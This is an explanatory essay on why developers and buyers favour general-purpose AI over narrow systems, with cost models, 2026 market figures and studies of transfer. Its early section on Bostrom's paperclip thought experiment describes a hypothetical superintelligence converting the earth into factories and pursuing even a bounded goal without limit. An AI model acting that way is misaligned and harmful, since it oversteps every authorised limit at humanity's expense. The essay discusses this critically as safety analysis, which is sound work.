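# Narrow function or general capability: why general-purpose AI systems are favoured, and what that means for safety

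## What do "narrow" and "general" mean, and what is being asked?

Developers build and train a narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system to perform one function, or a small set of closely related ones, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein. A general-purpose system can perform many unlike tasks, including some that its developer did not list in advance. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose systems, and people now use them for jobs, such as translation, that once had dedicated software. Researchers have wanted general systems since the field began. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) trace this aim in part to the General Problem Solver, a program of the late 1950s. Allen Newell and his colleagues hoped to use it to solve a range of problems and to develop a general theory of problem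 solving. The project failed, but it helped to make general intelligence a goal of AI research.

### The paperclip objection

One of the best-known warnings about general systems is a thought experiment about a machine with a mundane job. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns the earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. He used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. In his later book *Superintelligence* (2014), the machine is an AI "designed to manage production in a factory", and its final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, with the same result for the earth.

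An obvious objection is that a paperclip factory needs a machine to schedule wire deliveries and set the presses, not one that excels in practically every field. The LessWrong forum post *the idiot savant ai isnt an idiot* argues that an AI running such a factory would not need to enhance its own intelligence and could do without many other functions. *Book Review* (2019), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex about Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence*, extends the point to AI as a whole. Google Translate and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, were separate systems, and nobody had a reason to write one AI that did both jobs. According to the review, Drexler thinks this would probably remain true even when AI became superintelligent. Drexler, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre in Oxford, gave translation as his example of a service that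 could be safe and perhaps superintelligent too.

Boris Kriuk notes in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) that a single modern language model translates, summarises, answers questions and writes code. Translating a letter into Spanish doesn't require a system that can also program, but many people now use one. The objection was right about what the job requires but, at least for translation, wrong about what developers would build.

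In his 2003 paper, Bostrom uses the paperclip example to illustrate that a very intelligent system could pursue a completely arbitrary goal, and that well-meaning programmers might give it such a goal by mistake. He assumes the system has general intelligence, though he never claimed that making paperclips requires it. He grants that superintelligences able to think only about a restricted set of problems may be feasible, but sets these "domain-specific" systems aside for reasons of space.

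A narrow goal differs from a narrow set of abilities. John Danaher's summary of Bostrom's book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) discusses the suggestion that programmers could ask for a limited number of paperclips, say a million. Bostrom replied that the machine could never be completely certain it had made a million, so it would keep going to reduce the remaining doubt. Whether or not that reply is right, the machine it describes has a modest goal and enormous abilities, and the paperclip objection concerns the abilities.

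### Breadth, skill and autonomy

People who call an AI system "advanced" may have any of three properties in mind. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who argues against building smarter-than-human general systems, calls them generality, intelligence and autonomy in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Generality is the breadth of tasks that a system can perform or quickly learn. Intelligence, in his usage, is competence, or skill, at cognitive tasks. Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out steps without a person approving each one, and it ranges from passive tools to independent agents.

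Real systems combine these properties in different proportions. Deep Blue, IBM's 1990s chess computer, had skill without breadth; Bostrom remarked that it was smart only within one narrow domain, and even there not vastly superior to the best humans. Today's chess engines are far better than any human player but still only play chess. ChatGPT has breadth. It can summarise a contract, explain thermodynamics and debug a program, though its skill varies from task to task. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, has great skill but almost no autonomy, since a biologist submits a sequence, gets back a structure and decides what to do with it. A robot vacuum cleaner has more autonomy, since it moves around a room without anyone approving each turn, but it has little skill and no breadth.

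Breadth is also a matter of degree. Aguirre's list of general-purpose systems includes GPT-4, Claude and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned several board games and a collection of video games. MuZero is broader than Deep Blue but much narrower than a chatbot.

### How developers train these systems

Almost all current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights so that the network scores better at some task. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, often with images and sound as well. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks, such as one hospital's discharge letters. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or actions, a person or an automatic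 check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In prompting, a user or developer shapes the model's response without changing the weights, by writing instructions and perhaps a few examples into the text the model receives.

According to Aguirre, predicting text well requires so many different abilities that training a model on this one task produces a surprisingly general system. He therefore thinks it is misleading that some people have called language models narrow because their pretraining consists of a single task, predicting tokens. He also notes that training permanently fixes a Go program's goal, which is to win, whereas ChatGPT's user sets the goal for each task and can change it with the next prompt.

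### Three ways to get a product with one function

A hypothetical factory wants an assistant that orders spare parts. Its machines use up bearings, belts, seals and filters at different rates, and a missing seal that costs a few euros can stop a production line. A purchasing clerk now checks the stock, tracks delivery times, compares suppliers and places the orders. The assistant will take over only that job, so ordering parts is its intended function. Its scope, meaning the tasks, means and targets the factory has authorised, covers the stock database, a list of approved suppliers and a monthly budget.

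The manager can give the assistant exact or vague instructions. "When fewer than twenty of these bearings remain, order fifty" is exact, and an ordinary computer program could carry it out. "Make sure that line three never stops for lack of a part" is vague because it doesn't specify how large a reserve is worth paying for, or whether the assistant may approach a supplier who is not on the list.

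A developer could train a narrow model for this job from scratch on the factory's records of consumption, breakdowns and deliveries. The model would output a part number, a quantity and a date. It could not write to a supplier or read a contract, because it would not have been trained on language.

Another developer might fine-tune a pretrained general model on the factory's past orders and correspondence. This assistant can read a supplier's email, but how much else it can still do is uncertain. Kriuk notes that systems typically forget earlier tasks as they learn later ones, so fine-tuning may weaken or remove some of the model's general abilities. The developer does not choose which abilities are lost and has to test the model to find out which remain.

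A developer can also leave the general model unchanged and instruct it to order spare parts and decline every other request. The developer would probably add ordinary software that connects the model only to the ordering system. To the manager, this looks like the same product as the other two, a program that orders parts. But the model can still write computer code, draft a persuasive letter or discuss contract law, because the instructions and access limits affect when and where it uses those abilities without removing them.

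### What hangs on the definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill at particular tasks is the wrong evidence for general intelligence. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a given task, and the result says little about how it would cope with a new one. People tend to miss this because of how they judge each other. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and we can reasonably expect that person to have other talents (though how general human ability is remains in dispute). A chess program acquires its skill differently, so playing well is not a reason to expect other talents from it. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, meaning how much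 skill it gains, over some range of tasks, from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience.

He attached a condition that bears on the paperclip objection. Task skill is a good measure of success if and only if the whole aim is to handle the task as first specified. It is a poor measure for a system that must deal with situations its creator did not plan for, adapt to changes without a person's help, or take on other tasks later. The objection stands if ordering parts means keeping every bin above a minimum, since the factory then needs a narrow model. But if the system must also cope when a supplier goes bankrupt, or when a manufacturer discontinues a seal and offers two near-equivalents, the job includes cases that nobody wrote down. How many such cases a job contains is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies a great deal from one job to another.

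Kriuk defines "narrow" differently, in an independent monograph that reports no experiments. He calls a system narrow if a person has to change its behaviour from outside whenever new circumstances require it. By this definition, most large general models are narrow, because people keep rewriting their prompts, fine-tuning them and choosing which documents to feed them. "The human has been moved, not removed," he writes. Narrowness in this sense is a matter of degree, so a system that needs a hundred interventions per deployment is narrower than one that needs ten.

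The proposal draws attention to human work that the word "general" tends to hide, but it does not clearly separate adaptation by people from adaptation by the system. Kriuk treats prompting as adaptation by humans, yet he lists in-context learning, in which a model adjusts to material in its prompt, among the ways a system can reconfigure itself. If a supplier changes its part numbers, the clerk forwards the notice, and the assistant orders correctly from then on, the adaptation could be attributed to either the clerk or the assistant.

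These definitions classify the same product differently. The ordering assistant, which is a general model given instructions, is narrow by function but general by ability. Kriuk would also call it narrow, as long as the clerk has to rewrite the prompt whenever the purchasing rules change. Chollet would judge it by how quickly it learns work unlike purchasing. If a regulator exempted "narrow AI" from a rule and defined it by function, a general model labelled as a single-purpose tool would be exempt. Under Kriuk's definition, most chatbots on the market would be exempt.

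A system's abilities matter most for safety because they limit what it could do if its instructions failed. Aguirre writes that narrow AI, like ordinary software, is predictable in its scope and behaviour even when its results are not. A chess program may play a move that no grandmaster foresaw, but it will still be playing chess. The people who deploy a general system cannot be sure even what kinds of things it will do.

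They also cannot find out simply by testing. Raji and colleagues argue that no finite benchmark can capture general ability, even within one field such as vision or language. They compare the well-known test sets to a museum in a *Sesame Street* picture book that claims to show everything in the world, but whose last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outdoors. They were criticising inflated claims of progress, but their reasoning applies equally to reassurances about what a model cannot do, because a fixed set of tests cannot show that a general model lacks an ability nobody thought to test for.

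### Two separate questions

Why developers and buyers favour general systems is a factual question about costs, performance and what customers ask for, but whether they should is a judgement that also involves people who had no part in the purchase. Aguirre, for example, explains the drive towards general systems by rivalry between companies and between states, and by the chance to capture a significant share of a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year. Yet he concludes that people should build powerful but controllable tools instead. The factory might likewise have sound commercial reasons to install a general model that could bring risks its neighbours would never have accepted.

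One argument bears on both questions. Most instructions people give at work are vague, and following them well requires working out what the speaker meant, which seems to take knowledge from far outside the job. Bostrom relied on a similar idea in 2003, when he suggested that people need not always define a goal in detail, because they could enlist a superintelligence to work out what they really intended. If the argument is sound, an assistant that takes "make sure that line three never stops" as the manager meant it will have abilities its designer never set out to give it, whichever way the developer builds it. If not, the factory can have a good assistant without those abilities.

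## Why is one general system often cheaper and more valuable than many narrow ones?

The factory that wants an assistant to order spare parts will probably rent a general model, although the job needs little of what the model can do. The usual explanation is cost. AISafety.info's *Why might people build AGI rather than better narrow AIs?* argues that building a narrow system for every task would take a great deal of money and time, while a developer can apply one more general system to many tasks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for a system with abilities about as broad as a person's.) The argument holds only if the design is simple enough to scale up, as the transformer, the type of neural network behind the GPT models, has been. The general system must also not lose too much skill at individual tasks or need too much extra computing power.

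### A model of the costs

Suppose there are *k* tasks with *q* uses each. A narrow system handles one task and costs *F* to build and *c* per use. A general system costs *G* to build once, *a* to adapt to each task (writing the instructions, connecting the software, testing the result) and *g* per use. Suppose also, for now, that both kinds of system do each task equally well.

Narrow systems for all the tasks then cost *k*(*F* + *cq*), and the general system costs *G* + *k*(*a* + *gq*). The general system is cheaper when

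*k* > *G* / (*F* − *a* − (*g* − *c*)*q*)

provided that the denominator is positive. The denominator is the saving on one task. The developer avoids the building cost *F*, pays the adaptation cost *a* instead, and pays the extra running cost *g* − *c* on every use. There must be enough tasks for these savings to repay *G*.

Take an invented case in which a narrow system costs $2 million to build, adapting the general one costs $50,000 per task, each use of the general one costs a cent more, and the general one costs $1 billion to build. With 10 million uses per task, the saving is $1.85 million a task, so the general system is cheaper from 541 tasks upwards. The number of uses changes the answer a great deal:

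| Uses per task | Saving per task | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1.94 million | 516 |
| 10 million | $1.85 million | 541 |
| 100 million | $0.95 million | 1,053 |
| 150 million | $0.45 million | 2,223 |
| 1 billion | −$8.05 million | none suffices |

If each task is run a billion times, the general system's extra cent per use adds up to $10 million per task, five times the price of a narrow system. Adding tasks increases the loss, so the narrow systems are cheaper however many tasks there are.

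The factory faces an easier choice than the developer because someone else has already paid *G*. If it can rent the general model at *g* per use, its total cost is $50,000 plus the running cost, compared with $2 million plus a slightly lower running cost for a narrow system. The two totals are equal at 195 million uses, which an assistant that places forty orders a day would take more than 13,000 years to reach.

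A developer that charged only *g* would never recover its billion. If its customers bring 10,000 tasks with 10 million uses each, it needs a markup of one cent per use, and a buyer's break-even point falls to 97.5 million uses. With only 541 such tasks, the markup would need to be about 18.5 cents, and the break-even point would fall to about 10 million uses. The developer therefore has a strong reason to sell to as many different kinds of customers as it can find.

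The one-cent gap is invented but close to real prices. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment-research profile of the company that makes Claude, lists its Sonnet 5.5 model at $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output. A request with 2,000 tokens in and 500 out would cost 0.9 cents. The same request would cost 4.5 cents on the more expensive Fable 5.1 model. If a narrow system cost almost nothing to run, the break-even point at that price would be about 43 million uses. Long jobs cost much more, because a model working through a set of files may call itself many times before it finishes.

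The break-even point also shifts as prices change. Anthropic claims that its newest Opus model costs customers about 40% less per task than the previous one (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). A cut that narrowed the gap in the invented case from 1 cent to 0.6 cents would raise the buyer's break-even point from 195 million uses to 325 million. Every customer gets such a cut at once, whereas the owner of a narrow system has to pay for improvements to it. Specialised chips can lower the break-even point by reducing *c*.

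The adaptation cost is harder to estimate. Wladawsky-Berger (2019) quotes the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who say that very widely used technologies need large, often unmeasured investments and require firms to rethink how they organise production. If that raised the adaptation cost from $50,000 to $1.5 million per task, the general system would have to handle about 2,500 tasks to break even, instead of 541. But a factory that installs a narrow ordering system also has to retrain its clerk and clean up its stock records, so only the extra reorganisation that the general system requires should count against it.

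General models may also make narrow systems cheaper to build, because they can write software and prepare training data. If they cut *F* to $200,000, the general system in the invented case would have to cover more than 20,000 tasks to be cheaper, and a buyer would break even at 15 million uses. The cost argument therefore depends on narrow systems remaining expensive to build.

### Rare tasks, unknown needs and handovers

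The formula compares two ways of automating the same tasks, but many tasks would never justify building a narrow system. Suppose the factory answers 2,000 customs queries a year, and automating them would save $20 each, or $40,000 a year. A $2 million narrow system would take fifty years to repay its cost, even if it were free to run. A $50,000 adaptation of a general system would take fifteen months. For many smaller jobs, such as reading one recall notice in Portuguese, adapting the general system only means typing a request. A firm may have thousands of these jobs that wouldn't be automated without a general system.

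Buyers also don't know everything they will need. Suppose the factory's purchasing department could face ten new demands next year, such as certificates of origin for every part, and each has a one-in-ten chance of arising. The factory should expect about one of them but can't tell which. Buying ten narrow systems in advance would cost $20 million, and most would sit idle. Building one system after a demand appears would cost $2 million and take some months. With a general model, the factory can wait until a demand appears and then pay to adapt the model. This option is most valuable when needs change quickly and a dedicated system takes long to build.

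With a single interface, users don't have to learn several products or decide which one to use for each request. Anthropic began merging its chat application and its office-work agent in September 2026. According to Rijo, users of the merged product can go from a simple question to a task of many steps in the same conversation. The clerk might ask why bearing prices have risen and then, without opening another program, have the assistant request three quotes.

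Handovers between tools cost more than they seem to, and Amdahl's law gives the reason. The rule comes from computer design. If a fraction *p* of a job's time becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. When *s* grows without limit, this approaches 1/(1 − *p*). Narrow tools that make 80% of a job instantaneous therefore speed it up at most fivefold.

Suppose an order takes the clerk 50 minutes: 40 for forecasting, comparing prices and filling in forms, and 10 for reading suppliers' emails and copying details between programs. Narrow tools that did the first three tasks instantly would still leave the clerk 10 minutes of work. A general assistant that did all five tasks in a tenth of the time would finish in 5 minutes. It would be twice as fast over the whole order, even though it is slower than the narrow tools at each task they do.

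That advantage disappears if the clerk spends 5 minutes checking the general assistant's work. The owners of narrow tools can also connect them with ordinary software, so that a forecast goes straight into an order form without a clerk. A general system has the greatest advantage when the remaining steps vary too much for a fixed connection, as with emails from suppliers.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay comparing systems that act by themselves with systems that only advise people, also uses Amdahl's law. In its example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, so improving the algorithm can at most double the system's speed. The essay argues that customers will therefore remove the overseer, even if quality suffers somewhat. This argument supports autonomy, but a fully autonomous trading program may still do nothing except trade. The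 argument supports generality only where the person's remaining tasks are too varied for any single narrow program to take over.

Relying on one system for many tasks carries a risk that the formula leaves out. If a firm uses one general model for ordering, correspondence and contracts, a failure stops all three, whereas the failure of a separate ordering program stops only ordering. In ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, Jan Karstens of the software company Avantra recalls an order in the summer of 2026 to block foreign nationals from Anthropic's top models. He says the only way to comply in time was to switch the models off for everyone. In a poll of 500 US executives by the automation company Zapier, 47% of enterprises reported that they would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service. Zapier has an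 interest in the subject because it sells software that connects to many suppliers. Buyers can protect themselves because rival general models are fairly close substitutes. According to Sacra, companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them.

### General-purpose technologies

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, proposed that a few technologies drive whole eras of growth. They suggested the steam engine and the electric motor for the past, and semiconductors and computers for their own time. They define such a technology as pervasive, meaning that many industries use it as an input, and as having a lot of room for technical improvement. It also makes research in those industries more productive, which they call innovational complementarity. For instance, a better motor makes it more worthwhile to design a new machine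 tool around it.

General AI models fit this description fairly well. Many industries use them, each new version has improved on the last, and software companies design products around them. The description also explains why their value could be greater than the cost model shows. The cost model includes only existing tasks, but cheap access to a general system may lead people to invent new ones.

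A general-purpose technology can consist of many narrow systems. The electric motor powered whole industries, but each motor in a factory turns one fan or one conveyor belt. Neural networks would also qualify as a general-purpose technology even if every network did a single job. The history of steam and electricity therefore supports sharing a component that many people can adapt, but it doesn't show whether that component should be a method developers use to build many narrow systems or one trained model that does everything.

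The economic work also gives reasons to expect slow and uneven gains. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that there will be "too little, too late" innovation on both sides if suppliers and users deal with each other only through arm's-length sales. A supplier doesn't collect all the benefit its improvements bring to users, and neither side can easily forecast what the other will invent. This may be one reason model developers now build applications themselves, although that brings them into conflict with their customers. According to Sacra, Forbes reported that the contract-review company Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal.

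Helpman and Trajtenberg (1996), in *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, modelled how industries adopt a general-purpose technology one after another. In their model, each adoption starts a two-phase cycle, and sustained growth comes only at the end of the sequence. They used the transistor to examine what distinguishes early adopters from laggards. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, compared electricity with information technology in the United States. They found that electricity spread more broadly and that the productivity slowdown was stronger in the information-technology era. On this evidence, a technology can be general in principle and still earn most of its early money in a few industries.

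### Revenue and use in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic is a good test of whether buyers pay for general models, because it sells little else. It filed its updated prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, on November 2, 2026, before a planned public share sale. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the company's 2023 revenue at $41 million, and Sacra puts its 2025 revenue at about $4.6 billion. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, thirteen times the figure for the same months of 2025.

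Sacra puts ChatGPT above a billion weekly users in August 2026 and Google's Gemini app above a billion monthly users. Many of these users pay nothing, so the counts are a weak measure of value, but they show that demand for general systems extends well beyond specialists.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed during 2026. Quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion and then to $17 billion, so quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) cites the analyst Henry Blodget's calculation that monthly growth dropped from 88% in February to 4% in September. Summer may explain part of the slowdown. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* also raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is approaching saturation.

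Revenue also has to cover the cost of the general system, and the evidence from Anthropic's accounts is mixed. The company made an operating loss of $1.3 billion over the nine months, which is small compared with its revenue. (Its net loss of $104 billion came mostly from accounting charges on notes that convert into shares.) But it has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, most of them for computing capacity and some running to 2045. In the formula a developer pays *G* only once, but real developers keep training new models, partly because competitors do, so they have to earn *G* back repeatedly. Nobody outside the company can neatly separate its spending on training from the cost of serving customers, because the same computers can do both.

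Anthropic's customer figures lend some support to the argument from rare tasks. About 11,900 customers paid at least $100,000 each over twelve months and together provided 74% of revenue, while some 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. Each small customer paid roughly $230 on average, far too little to fund a dedicated system. But Anthropic depends more on its large customers. Five of them brought in about a quarter of revenue over nine months, according to Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*.

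Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code, the company's programming agent, the biggest driver of its revenue, with sales running at more than $2.5 billion a year in February 2026. The Irish Times adds that Anthropic and its rivals are still looking for a much bigger market beyond coding. Rijo reports that office workers who have the business version of Claude and don't write code spend under $75 a month on average. The prospectus also names finance, healthcare and manufacturing among the industries Anthropic is targeting, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*, but that doesn't show that Anthropic has made sales in them.

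None of these figures gives coding's exact share, but they weaken any claim that buyers already pay for the full breadth of these models. If most of the money comes from programming, a system that could only program might in principle earn most of it. It is less clear how narrow such a system could be, because a programmer's request may concern payroll rules, a shipping company's tariffs or the navigation of a Mars rover, for which NASA engineers used Claude Code. Programmers may also be the early adopters in a sequence like the one Helpman and Trajtenberg describe, since they can install a new tool themselves and test its output at once. The figures for 2026 are consistent both with demand that stays concentrated in programming and with demand that later spreads to other fields.

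High spending does not prove high value either. Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier, which suggests they wanted more of the product. But Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported cost savings of less than 10% from AI. Some of the AI spending may have gone to experiments, or to faster work that companies don't count as a saving.

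Narrow systems also earn large sums. Google and Meta each take in well over $100 billion a year from advertising, and they depend on systems that predict which advertisement or video a given person will click on. The prediction models don't account for all of that revenue, since the companies also own the audience, but it is several times Anthropic's revenue. The cost model explains why this work went to narrow systems. Predictions are made billions of times a day, so even a tiny extra cost per use from a general system would soon exceed the cost of building a dedicated one. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no plan to sell advertisements, though it has committed at least $269 billion to computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell them.

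### Is generality only a bundle of abilities?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that nobody wants generality for its own sake. People want translation, working code, correct sums and a parts order that arrives on time. If separate narrow systems supplied all of these at the same price, it is hard to say what a buyer would be missing. "General" would then be a convenient word for a long list, which could even include the ability to adapt. The only question left would be which way of supplying the list costs less.

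The usual reply is that nobody can list every need in advance. The factory did not know in spring that it would need certificates of origin in autumn, so it could not have ordered a system for them. Chollet distinguishes between having skills and acquiring them. A system with a thousand fixed abilities is better than one with a hundred extendable abilities if the thousand cover every need. If new needs keep appearing, the second system may be worth more because it can extend each ability to similar tasks.

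The sceptic is right that adaptability is valuable for what it does, like everything else on the list. But a developer can supply translation alone, whereas a system that meets unforeseen needs must be able to do things nobody listed. How far beyond the list it must go depends on the buyer. The factory's unforeseen needs will mostly concern suppliers, shipping and customs, and hardly ever virology or divorce law, so they would justify only a system that is flexible about purchasing. The factory gets one that can also discuss viruses and divorce because hospitals and law firms rent the same model, and their payments help make it cheap.

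## Does broad training make a system better at a single job?

The cost comparison assumed that general and narrow systems do each task equally well. If broad training makes a system better at every job, even a factory that could afford a dedicated ordering system has a reason to rent the general one. If broad training makes it worse, the factory has to weigh a lower price against more mistakes.

Researchers use the term "transfer" when training on some tasks improves a model's performance on another, and "negative transfer" when it makes performance worse. The ordering assistant could benefit from transfer because different tasks share sub-skills. Finding a delivery date in a supplier's email is much like finding a hearing date in a court letter, so a model that has read many emails and letters needs few of the factory's own emails to learn the task. Training on other tasks can also provide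 data that the job lacks. The factory might have records of 50,000 orders but only two supplier bankruptcies, while the web has descriptions of thousands. And a model may be unable to learn a complex skill until it has learned simpler ones, much as children learn their times tables before they multiply long numbers.

Comparing products on the market is a poor way to measure transfer. General models tend to be larger and newer than narrow ones, and their developers use more computing power on them, so any of these differences could explain a better score. A controlled experiment would hold size, age and computing power fixed and change only the range of tasks in training.

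### The parity experiment

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, came close to this with small networks and an artificial task based on parity. The parity of a string of zeros and ones is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even, so 1011 has parity 1 and 0110 has parity 0.

Each input had 64 task bits and 4 control bits. Each control bit stood for one subtask, which was to give the parity of a fixed set of 4 task bits. No two sets overlapped. The network had to learn which bits mattered from examples paired with the correct answer. When all four control bits were on, the correct answer was the parity of all 16 relevant bits.

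This 16-bit task is made up of the smaller ones, because the parity of all 16 bits equals the parity of the four groups' parities. For example, the groups 1011, 0110, 1000 and 1111 have parities 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the parity of 1010 is 0. The four groups contain ten ones in total, an even number, so the parity of all 16 bits is also 0.

Michaud and his colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four subtasks and the composite task, and another 40 on the composite task alone. Of the networks trained on the mixture, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion samples, and those typically needed fewer than 200 million. None of the networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within 2 billion. The networks trained on the mixture saw fewer examples of the composite task, which made up only 400 million of every 2 billion samples.

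Parity is hard to learn because training proceeds in small steps, and almost no small step improves the score. A network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits still gets only half its answers right, since the bit it ignores can always reverse the result. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose the 4 bits in a subtask. Training doesn't try the combinations one by one, but these numbers give an idea of how much easier the subtasks are.

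One explanation from Michaud and colleagues is that the network computes the four small parities in its first layer, so its second layer has to learn only the parity of those four results rather than of all 16 bits. Consistent with this, networks with two hidden layers learned faster than networks with one, and 27 of them succeeded compared with 19. But the 19 successful single-layer networks had no second hidden layer in which to combine the results, so training on the subtasks must also help in some other way.

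The paper calls the task "fairly contrived" and leaves open whether real tasks show effects this strong. It also notes that in many fields, developers can train good narrow models using only data from that field. Self-driving cars, for instance, don't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

The experiment also supports a weaker claim than the one people often make for general systems. The helpful extra tasks were exactly the components of the target task, and a network that can do all five parity tasks is still very narrow. A developer who knew which simple skills purchasing depends on could train a model on those and leave out virology. For most jobs, though, nobody knows which skills those are. Training on a vast range of text lets developers include the necessary skills without identifying them, but it also includes a great deal else.

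How much broad training helps with a single job depends partly on what large models have learned, which Michaud and colleagues treat as an open question. If a model's generality comes from a large collection of separate skills, a specialised system with the right selection of those skills should be just as good at its job. If the generality comes from a single general way of solving problems, a narrow system that performs as well may be hard to build.

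### Programming contests

Contest programming is a more realistic test. Competitors write programs to solve difficult puzzles, and hidden test cases check whether the programs work. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared a system it had specialised for these contests with earlier and later general models. All were reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

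OpenAI's general-purpose model o1 reached a rating of 1673 on the contest site Codeforces, higher than 89% of competitors. To make the specialised system, o1-ioi, OpenAI continued o1's reinforcement learning on programming problems and designed a selection procedure by hand. The system wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem and ran them on test inputs it had also generated. It grouped programs that gave identical outputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. The extra training raised the rating to 1807, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. The hand-designed procedure therefore accounted for about three quarters of the gain from specialising.

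The next general model, o3, reached 2724 without that procedure. The results for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, were similar. The specialised system scored 213 of 600 points, while o3, which OpenAI tested on the same problems afterwards, scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI chose o3's 50 submissions by a much simpler rule, taking the attempts that had used the most computation. o3 also carried out part of the missing procedure itself. When a solution was hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple and compared the outputs of the two.

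This result doesn't show that generality beats specialisation. OpenAI gave o3 more reinforcement learning than o1, and the version that took the olympiad test had more recent training data. o3's training also included code, so the job was not new to it. The comparison with the fewest other differences is between o1 and the specialised o1-ioi, which won easily. A specialised version of o3 might have done better than o3, but OpenAI did not report one.

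A later study, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing this. It describes how NVIDIA prepared a large language model for the 2026 olympiad. The general procedure has five rounds. In each, the model writes up to 200 programs per problem and submits ten varied ones, and their scores guide the next round. For the contest, the team trained the model on solutions from a better teacher model, compressed it to run faster, and expanded the last round to 1,000 programs with a more elaborate selection step.

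The competition system scored 535.4 points in a live run, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant. After the contest, the team ran the general procedure five times on the same problems. It averaged 521.72 points, with scores between 495.0 and 545.8. The live run, which also used the competition-specific stage, scored 13.68 points above that average, a difference of less than 3%. The best run of the general procedure beat the live run, and one live run is not enough to tell whether the competition-specific stage helped.

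NVIDIA's model is "general" only in a limited sense in this comparison, because it had already been trained on hundreds of thousands of worked solutions to contest problems. The study is better evidence of the value of that earlier training. On the 2025 olympiad, with a single attempt at each problem, contest training raised a small model's score from 21.7% to 48.5% of the points, but a much larger model's only from 45.5% to 50.7%. The larger model probably had less to gain, but it also received much less contest training, and the team used reinforcement learning only on the small one.

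GLM-5.2, a general model from another developer, scored 66.0% on the same test, higher than both specialised models. NVIDIA later used GLM-5.2 as the teacher for its competition system. Training on GLM-5.2's solutions brought the large model to 59.4%, still below the teacher's score. The specialised system therefore depended on broad training in two ways, because it began as a general language model and learned its speciality from another one.

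### Language models for finance and medicine

Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023), in *BloombergGPT*, presented a language model with 50 billion parameters that the financial-data company Bloomberg had trained from scratch. Slightly more than half of the training text was financial, including news and company filings from 2007 to 2022, and the rest was general. They reported that the model clearly outperformed existing models on financial tasks and roughly matched or beat them on general ones. They also argued that general models could not replace domain-specific ones, because smaller models trained only on scientific or medical text had beaten general models in those fields.

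Google adapted an existing general model to medicine instead. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) lists the second version, Med-PaLM 2, among specialised models with strong results on medical questions. It also says there is no conclusive evidence that such models consistently beat general ones in everyday clinical work. Even on written tests, according to *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, a prompting method called Medprompt enabled a general model to match or exceed the results of medical fine-tuning. Medprompt chose relevant worked examples for each question, had the model write out its reasoning, and combined the model's answers across different orderings of the options.

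Recent comparisons in finance separate the effect of specialising from that of the underlying model. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find 4,123 errors planted in 973 financial documents, most of them Chinese. Models were graded by F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model with 7 billion parameters, scored 9.85%. Two finance models built on it, Dianjin-R1 and Fin-R1, scored 15.81% and 3.19% respectively. Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of almost the same size, scored 39.99%.

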